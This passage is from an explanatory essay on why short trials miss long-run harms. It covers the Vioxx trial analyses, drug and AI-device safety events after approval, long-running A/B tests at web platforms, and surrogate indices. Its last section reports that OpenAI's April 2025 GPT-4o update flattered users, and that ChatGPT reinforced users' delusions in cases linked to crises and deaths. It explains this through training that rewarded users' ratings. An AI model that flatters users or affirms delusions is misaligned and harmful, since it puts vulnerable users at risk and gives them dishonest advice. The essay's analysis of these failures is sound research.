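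The paper, which Merck funded and several Merck employees co-wrote, reported that the increased risk "became apparent after 18 months." The 18-month claim mattered a lot in court. In one of the early trials, a widow blamed rofecoxib for the fatal heart attack of her husband, who had taken it for less than a month.

The evidence for this claim is fragile. The event rate on rofecoxib rose only modestly between the two halves of the trial. The difference between the groups grew mainly because the placebo rate fell by two thirds, and there is no obvious reason for the risk of heart attack and stroke to fall that much as people age. The confidence interval for the first 18 months also includes a doubling of risk. If rofecoxib had multiplied the risk by 1.92 throughout, the 42 early events would have split about 27 to 15 between rofecoxib and placebo, and the 30 later ones about 19 to 11. The actual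 split differs by only five patients in each half.

Some harms did start early. Blood pressure was higher on rofecoxib within four weeks. Rates of heart failure and fluid in the lungs had diverged by about five months, and by the end there were 17 cases on rofecoxib and four in the comparison group.

### The 2006 correction

Bresalier and colleagues had backed up the 18-month claim with a statistical test of whether the ratio between the two groups' risks stays constant over time. They had planned to measure time on a logarithmic scale, on which going from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as going from month 15 to month 30. But Merck's analysis used linear time, which gives the later months more weight.

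With linear time, the test gave P = 0.01, so if the ratio were constant, a change at least this large would appear by chance in about one trial in a hundred. With the planned logarithmic scale, it gave P = 0.07, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co corrects APPROVe trial analysis* reports that Merck found the error itself while reviewing data on patients who had stopped the drug, and said the overall results were unaffected.

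In June 2006 the journal removed the statements that risk increased after 18 months. The blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces the new wording, which says that the curves seemed to separate at 18 months but that the test did not reach significance. *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (Prakash, 2006) reported that the change undermined a key part of Merck's legal defense.

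A P value of 0.07 doesn't show that the ratio was constant, either. With so few events, the test could easily have missed a real change. Reanalyzing a single P value also couldn't reveal a raised risk throughout treatment, although CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* said that the correction did. The journal's statistical consultant said only that the data could not establish that a course shorter than 18 months was safe (NEJM Clinician, 2006).

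APPROVe ignored events that occurred more than 14 days after a patient's last dose, which could have hidden early harm. More patients quit rofecoxib than placebo (32% against 25%), often because of high blood pressure. If a patient stopped at month five and had a heart attack at month seven, the heart attack did not count. When the investigators added such events, the groups began to diverge around four to six months, according to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short Term Heart Risk*, though the early difference was not statistically significant.

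### What longer follow-up found

The final analysis of APPROVe, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment. Its slightly different measure combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes. The count was 59 on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a ratio of 1.79, which changed little over time. According to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, John Baron, one of the investigators, said that the data fit an early rise in risk that lasted about a year after treatment, but that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when it began and ended.

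Better evidence of early harm came from VICTOR, a British trial in people who had had surgery for bowel cancer, which Patient Care's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* describes. The trial ended early because rofecoxib was withdrawn, so half of the patients had taken their tablets for about seven months or less. Those on rofecoxib still had 2.66 times the risk of a clotting event, although there were only 23 events and the confidence interval was wide (1.03 to 6.86). In VIGOR, which used a higher dose, a fourfold or fivefold difference also appeared within nine months. An earlier study of older patients, which Bresalier and colleagues cite as a contrast with their own result, found the extra risk only in the first 90 days.

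Merck had some evidence on its side before 2004. A pooled analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients found no significant increase in risk against placebo or against painkillers other than naproxen. But those patients were followed for an average of only about six months each, or about 14,000 patient-years in total.

A risk can look late when it is only hard to measure. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a recent study of British medical records, compared current users with past users, adding the data year by year as they would have come in. The risk became statistically significant only after rofecoxib had been on the market for three years. But the estimate was 1.48 after two years and 1.46 after three, so the extra year of data narrowed the margin of error and barely changed the estimated risk.

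The heart attacks probably began within the first year, and more exposure with a placebo group would have revealed them sooner than a longer window would. There was still a delay in acting on them. The FDA received the VIGOR trial results in June 2000, the label gained a heart warning in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for another two and a half years. *Failing the Public Health* blames both Merck and the FDA for ignoring warning signs. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) replied for the company, calling any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false."

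### How often problems emerge after approval

Most drugs reach the market on less evidence than VIGOR provided. The main trials behind an approval usually enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If none of 1,000 patients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the products for a median of 11.7 years and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety announcements. They found 123 such events, which affected 32% of the products. Affected products had their first event a median of 4.2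 years after approval, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

That median includes the time it takes for doctors to start prescribing a drug, for reports to accumulate and for the FDA to act, so it doesn't measure how long a drug takes to cause harm. With rofecoxib, those steps took years even though the harm probably didn't. A safety event also doesn't mean that approval was a mistake, and only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

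Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs approved near the FDA's decision deadline. They were less common among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. The FDA may review drugs with clearer evidence more quickly, so this doesn't prove that speed is harmless.

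A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found a higher rate among cancer drugs. Of 52 that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 69% had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six drugs gained a boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

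Longer observation often reveals nothing new. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that companies had to run after approval, and several reported no significant new safety information. But none had a comparison group, so a rise in something as common as heart attacks would have been hard to detect.

With AI-enabled medical devices, by contrast, problems were concentrated soon after release. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through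 the same FDA process.

Part of this could be an artifact, because a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fourth year. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls at each age, using a method that allows for short follow-up. By that estimate, about 3.4% had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% in years two and three, and 1.7% in years four and five.

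These devices can reach the market without any prospective test on patients. Those with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the specialty and the period of clearance. Short trials might therefore have caught many of the failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA require such trials, or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

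## Search ads and phone notifications: tests that ran for months or years

With the heart drugs and rofecoxib, it was hard to tell whether a harm came late or the trials were too small to show it. Large web companies rarely have that problem because their tests can cover millions of people.

These companies use *A/B tests*, experiments in which they randomly give some users the existing version of a product (the control group) and others a new version (the treatment group). Holidays, news and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so a difference in clicks, sales or time spent should come from the change. Companies test search rankings, prices and new versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT this way.

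*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what experts from 15 online platforms know about long-run effects. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and in a group of 13 organizations most ran for two weeks or less. The platforms care more about results over a quarter or a year, such as how many people still use the product every day. But Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 tests a year and can't wait a year for each.

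### Novelty and primacy

With a novelty effect, people might try a new button out of curiosity and then stop using it. A *primacy effect* is the opposite, a response that grows as users learn what a feature is good for.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news homepage, msn.com. For some users, Microsoft replaced a button that led to the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one next to it rose by 27%. The increase then shrank day by day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected, and tried the next one to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users. A longer test would have shown the clicks fading, but the extra clicks were never a benefit, and counting how many people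 reached their email would probably have exposed the problem on the first day.

To detect such effects in ordinary tests, Sadeghi and colleagues compare how the two groups change over time. Let T₁ and Tₜ be the treatment group's average in the first period and in a later period t, and let C₁ and Cₜ be the same averages for the control group. Their estimate of what users have learned is

(Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁).

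Suppose treated users go from 10 clicks a day in week one to 9 in week three, while control users go from 8 to 8.5. The estimate is the treated group's change minus the control group's change, or −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, because the treatment's advantage has shrunk from 2 clicks to 0.5. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a busy news week. In the msn.com test, the estimate was negative (P = 0.0083).

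Early reactions can also make a change look more harmful than it is. In another Microsoft test, about 300,000 users saw a special page the first time they opened an application after an update. Over the first three days, they viewed the regular page 5.1% less than the control group did. By the end of the third week, the gap had shrunk to 1.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that, apart from learning, the change has the same effect every week. If a shopping feature matters more in December, the formula will count the seasonal difference as learning. Sadeghi and colleagues say such differences are rarely large enough to matter, but these differences were the main obstacle when Google studied its search ads.

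### How Google measured ad blindness

People who see many poor ads gradually stop clicking on them, which Google's engineers call ads blindness. Good ads gradually make people more willing to click, which is called ads sightedness. A search page with more ads can therefore be an aggressive system, earning more clicks today but making users less willing to click later. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they measured these effects at Google in their paper *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

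Running an A/B test for longer gives users time to learn, but it doesn't separate the effect of their learning from other changes. Suppose version B shows more ads and at first raises ad clicks by 10%. Over three months users learn to skip ads, which by itself would reduce the gain to 8%. But by then it is December, and advertisers are buying more ads and filling more of B's extra slots, which adds three points. The test now shows a gain of 11%. Using Microsoft's formula, an analyst would conclude that learning had raised the gain by one point, although it had lowered it by two. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for such shifts with statistical models, because the learned effects were small and too many other factors could change the main effect.

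Their first solution was to add a *post-period*. They ran A against B for months, keeping each user in the same group, then gave everybody A and kept measuring. Both groups now saw the same version in the same week, so the current ads couldn't explain a difference in clicks. If the former B users clicked 2% less often than the others, their months with B must have changed their habits. The researchers also compared the groups before the test, when both had A, to check that they started out alike.

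Measurements taken after a test ends can also show that users learned little. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that in a Spotify test of personalized podcast recommendations, the large differences between groups shrank quickly once the test ended, and some disappeared, which suggests that the recommendations had an effect only while they were on the screen.

A post-period gives no result until the treatment is over, but Google's second design gives results during it. One group gets B every day. Each day, Google also draws a new random group from a large pool of users who otherwise get A, and shows that group B for the day. Both groups see B on the same date, so the season and any system updates affect them equally. Because the first group has had weeks of B and the second has had almost none, the gap between them measures what users have learned so far.

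Google's treatments usually lasted about three months. In ten studies of changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then leveled off. The results fit an exponential curve reasonably well:

learned effect after t days = L(1 − e^(−rt)).

Here L is the final effect and r is the speed of learning. The ten changes had different final effects, but the same r worked for all of them.

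A short test can miss most of an effect that builds slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If that effect starts at zero and follows Google's curve, a test that averages it over the first two weeks will capture about 15% of its final size. After three months, the effect will have reached 88%.

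Google used these studies to predict long-run effects from ad quality, which it could measure early. Each study took months and supplied only one data point, so the researchers had very little data. They also found changes to page design much harder to model. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to put more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, it cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues write that this was good for both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) suggest in *Focus on the Long-Term* that other websites could also show fewer ads without losing money in the long run.

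LinkedIn's results were less dramatic. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used Google's second design. They kept about a million members at each fixed density of ads, while about 50 million others had a 0.42% chance of seeing a changed density. More ads led to fewer clicks per ad, but over three months the learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Showing more ads generally still increased revenue. Most of the learned effects were still changing at three months, and they were largest among members who seldom visited. A member who opens LinkedIn once a month would see the new density only about three times during the test.

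### Pandora's ads over 21 months

A longer test at Pandora, a US internet radio service, found that listeners can take more than a year to react fully. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the ads that almost 35 million listeners heard between June 2014 and April 2016. Listeners got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, and each break had one ad, two ads, or alternated between one and two. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% kept the usual service. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

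A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% early in the test and by 0.07% at the end. The effect grew for a year and mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months. The early estimate was too low by a factor of three, even with about 1.8 million people in each group.

Most of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it. Only about 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. If people were leaving gradually rather than switching off during an ad, a one-month test would have ended before most of them left.

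It is less clear whether the early estimate would have led to a bad decision. One more ad an hour was an increase of about 28%, and by the final estimate it reduced listening by 2%. Pandora would still have played about 25% more ads in total, compared with about 27% by the early estimate. More ads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. The early estimate was badly wrong about the size of listeners' reaction, but that error would change the decision only if the two options were close.

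The right length for a test can also depend on which outcome the company cares about. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports on a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. As before, listening took more than a year to settle, but subscriptions took less than six months.

### When the long-run result has the opposite sign

The results of Facebook's notification test did reverse over time. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time than the control group. A two-week test would have favored the more aggressive choice of sending every notification. Cutting notifications doesn't always reduce use at first, however. In separate work on Instagram, Meta (2022) sent far fewer notifications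 by choosing the people and messages for which a notification would make the most difference, and saw no decline in use.

Facebook found another reversal with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users from whom a company withholds a change for months or years to measure its long-run effect. For these users, Facebook ranked posts without several of its quality measures, including those against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After one month they were more active than other users by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the holdout's level after three months. Both reversals may have happened before anyone measured them.

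Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users at first worked harder to rephrase their searches, then gradually came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* warns that a search engine can gain queries this way at first but lose customers over time. A company that counted successful searches instead of all searches might not need the longer test.

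The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that reversals are rare, and that they seem more common in published work because they are interesting. Reversals are more likely when a company changes how it judges the quality of content, gets more money from a game's players, or changes prices. In 2012, Microsoft researchers looked for tests in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gives an example of an early result that lasted. Several platforms kept some users on mostly chronological feeds, and those users spent much less time on the platforms for months or years.

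However, the evidence on reversals comes from an unusual set of tests. Companies tend to stop ordinary tests early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long tests for their most important changes. If a feature looked terrible in the first week, they probably stopped testing it, even if it would have looked good after a year.

### Nine years without ads

If the annoyance of ads builds up over time, Facebook should be able to detect it, because it has kept a group of users almost free of ads since 2013. When someone joins, Facebook randomly and permanently assigns them to see ads in the newsfeed or not. About 0.5% of users are in the ad-free group.

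Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,083 people from both groups in 13 countries in 2022. They offered each person a random sum between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out the offer for a few of those who accepted. The estimated sum at which half of users would accept was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them.

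An earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) gives a 95% interval for the effect of ads that runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25 a month. It also reports that people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, which the researchers think may be because ads lead people to other sites. An evaluator who measured welfare by time spent would have concluded that ads made Facebook much worse for its users.

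There was also no sign that the harm grew with years of exposure. According to slides on the study by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, among the third of users who had joined Facebook most recently, people with ads valued it $2.29 less than people without ads. Among the third who had been on it longest, people with ads valued it $1.64 more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The survey could reach only people who still used Facebook, so ads would look better if they had driven some people away. The two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time, though, which makes a large difference in departures less likely. People without ads were somewhat more likely to answer the survey (3.1% against 2.4%). Several of the researchers work for Meta. The study compared ordinary ads with almost none, so it doesn't show what would happen if Facebook doubled them. We also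 can't tell whether a short test would have given the same answer, because nobody asked these users for their valuations in their first weeks. But a large harm that builds up over years should have appeared here, at least among those who stayed.

### Predicting the long run with a surrogate index

Few companies can run a test for nine years, so many try to predict the long-run result from early measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. Their method requires data from the new experiment, which include only the early measures, and older data on other people, which include both the early measures and the final outcome.

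Suppose smaller classes raise math scores by four points and reading scores by two. In older school records, each extra point in math goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with 0.3. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. More generally, a person's *surrogate index* is the average final outcome among people in the older data with the same early measures and background. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the new experiment and compare the two groups' averages.

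The method depends on three assumptions:

- Nothing else that affects the outcome differs systematically between the treatment and control groups, once researchers adjust for background. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measures. This is Prentice's test for surrogate endpoints, which researchers can't run on these two sets of data because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.
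- The early measures predict the final outcome equally well in the older data and in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using data from three other places in the state. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the program's measured effect on employment over nine years. Their standard errors were 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full results. The result is encouraging, though the test was fairly easy because the older data came from people in the same state who could also enter the program. The researchers want others to build a library of indexes that work for particular kinds of program.

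Netflix tested a simpler version. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its result at 63 days. The predictions and the actual 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% were also significantly positive at 63 days. The predictions identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the longer tests, but none of the changes they favored turned out to be significantly harmful.

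Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed improvements are worth accepting, because Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for them and the shorter cycle leaves room for up to four times as many tests. The argument is a good one when applied to small recommendation changes whose effects settle within two months. If the effects took as long to appear as they did at Pandora, even the 63-day result would be a poor guide to the long-term effect.

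Permanent changes cause a further problem because users keep experiencing them after the early measurements end. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that this is true of many experiments. If two Pandora listeners both listened for ten hours in their first two weeks, one with the usual ads and one with twice as many, the index gives them the same prediction. It ignores the doubled ads that the second listener will hear over the next 20 months, which is when most of the effect appeared.

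Predicting later behavior from early behavior is even harder for a new kind of product, because it has no past users to learn from. Researchers can borrow data from another product, but a daily visit to a news site may mean something different from a daily conversation with a chatbot. Sigerson and colleagues say that an index built from one type of change works well only for that type, so one based on notification tests could mislead a company about search rankings. Even for the same type, an index can fail once people try to raise it directly. If users who were active on day 7 usually stayed, a company could send everyone a notification that day, raising the early measure without making anyone more likely to stay.

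Data collected without random assignment adds another bias. People with plenty of free time use a service heavily both now and a year from now, so early use predicts later use even if increasing early use has no effect on later use. At Pandora, Goli and colleagues tried several standard methods for correcting such biases. With some of them, the records suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased subscriptions. The experts advise learning an index from past long experiments if possible, but few companies have run enough of them.

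### The costs and flaws of holdouts

A company needs at least a few long experiments even to check an index. During each one, its engineers have to keep an old version working, and if the new version is better, people in the holdout go without it for months or years.

People also leave during a long test, and this can make a harmful change look good. Suppose 50 heavy users each spend ten hours a week on a service and 50 light users each spend two, so the average is six. A new feature drives away 20 of the light users and changes nothing else. The average among those who remain rises to seven hours, while total use falls from 600 hours to 560. To avoid this error, the company can count everyone originally assigned to a group and record zero hours for those who left, as Goli and colleagues did when they measured total listening. But the company then has to keep track of people, and if it identifies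 them by cookies, small files stored in the browser, somebody who deletes them may come back as a new user in the other group.

Users can also affect one another. If fewer notifications lead people to post less, their friends in the control group will have less to read and may also use the service less. Use would then fall in both groups, and the difference between them would understate the harm. Such interference also limits what researchers can learn from the ad-free group. Its members use a Facebook funded by other people's ads, and if nobody saw ads, the posts, the products on sale and their prices might all change.

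Finally, the product keeps changing during the test. Companies often give every new feature to one group and withhold them all from the other, so after two years the test measures the combined effect of many changes. Sigerson and colleagues list how to separate the effects of each change as an unsolved problem. Even if a company doesn't change its software, a recommendation algorithm that learns from new data will behave differently by the end of the test.

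## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and month-long trials of chatbots

Chatbot companies run the same kind of A/B tests as search engines and social networks. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several new versions of ChatGPT on some of its users, released the one those users liked best, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people absurdly. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

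In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But the flattery was obvious almost at once, and the harms that seem to have built up slowly also involved other versions of ChatGPT, so the update isn't a simple case of a trial that ended too soon.

### How OpenAI chose the update

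OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and reviewed the update, a new version of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision to release the update, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

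During training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them on several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It now believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

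According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check." The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI chose to trust the A/B tests. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

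OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Would a longer test have helped?

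A longer A/B test might well have picked HH again. OpenAI's tests measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and users tend to reward agreeable answers. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the average user may have gone on liking HH. Two trials described later in this section suggest the preference would have lasted. People who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks kept rating it as more helpful than a neutral one, and people who used a warm chatbot for a month still found it more engaging than a cold one at the end, though by a smaller margin.

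The test had another weakness that extra time would not have fixed. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both HH's training and its evaluation. If users reward flattery too much, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the added flattery then raises its score on a test that uses the same ratings. Comparing several candidates makes this worse, since the one that flatters most effectively has the best chance of winning.

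A tester could have checked for sycophancy quickly by asking the model for its opinion of fifty bad business plans and counting how many it praised. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although it had listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid and had begun work on a test. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

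A better argument for asking users again later is that they may come to regret advice they liked at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which a chatbot risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found that users gave them a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was lower in conversations with signs that users' values or actions had already been distorted, many of which included expressions of regret. If such regret is common, a company could learn something by asking users about the advice a month later. Running an ordinary A/B test for a month wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't include that question.

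OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It has also said that it will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B tests look good. But the company still had an incentive to get users to return daily, one of the measures on which HH had won. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

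### The version that came back

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. GG had already been in use for about a month, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

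Over that spring and summer, some users talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. It told one that she could speak to spirits in another dimension, and another that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The effects lasted hours for some people and weeks or months for others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to the hospital and three died. In one of the best-known cases of a user's death, Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, and took his life in April. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

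An A/B test that counts return visits would record such harm as success, because a user with a growing delusion may come back every day, and each visit raises the new version's score.

It is much harder to say how often ChatGPT caused these crises. Press reports and lawsuits have no comparison group, and people had delusions and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, says that a support group has compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot, so it would account for many cases even if it were no worse than other models. The same article quotes a man who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, and nobody has counted such cases.

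GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits should be consolidated. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed that October. Litigation revealed internal documents about rofecoxib years after the drug's trials, and it may reveal OpenAI's internal documents too.

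### How many users a test would need

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides a rough baseline for checking whether an update is causing more mental health crises. The company estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users.

The 0.07% figure is good enough for working out how large a test needs to be, but it doesn't measure how many cases ChatGPT caused, because some of these people would have had the same symptoms without it. It also doesn't measure the rate in April, because OpenAI published it after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o.

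Let p₁ be the share of users who show signs with the old version and p₂ the share with the new one. The number of users needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If the update doubles the rate from 0.035% to 0.07%,

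n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00105 / 0.00035² ≈ 67,000.

In a test of that size, about 23 people using the old version and 47 using the new one would show signs. With 10,000 users per group, the expected numbers would be 3.5 and 7, and the test would detect the doubling less than one time in five.

The calculation assumes that the company recognizes every case and never raises a false alarm. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged even one healthy user in a thousand, the test would need almost three times as many people.

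| Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 0.035% to 0.07% | 67,000 |
| From 0.035% to 0.07%, with false alarms for 0.1% of users in both groups | 195,000 |
| From 0.07% to 0.084% (a rise of one fifth) | 616,000 |

OpenAI could have run any of these tests. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 67,000 people were about one user in 7,500. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. If the rate of such distress had doubled among all 500 million users, an extra 175,000 people would have shown signs of it in a given week.

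If the signs took a month of use to develop, a two-week test would miss the increase no matter how many users it included, just as the 30-day trial missed System B's delayed losses.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers were already running longer trials before the April update, although OpenAI didn't use them to decide on launches. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people.

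The differences between the groups were small. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. The researchers adjusted these results for how long people used the chatbot. Because the assigned version affected how long they used it, the results are not purely randomized comparisons. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while people who used the expressive voice averaged 6.16.

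Fang and colleagues were surprised to find that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, spent less time with other people, and depended more on the chatbot, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT more. Somebody going through a divorce might talk to it more and also become lonelier because of the divorce.

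The trial also can't show whether a month of ChatGPT is good or bad for people overall, since every group used a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far less than the people in the Times' cases.

In a parallel study, OpenAI analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of users, so their effects might not show up in platform-wide averages. The study was published in March 2025, a month before OpenAI relied on such averages in deciding to release HH.

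### A month with a warm chatbot

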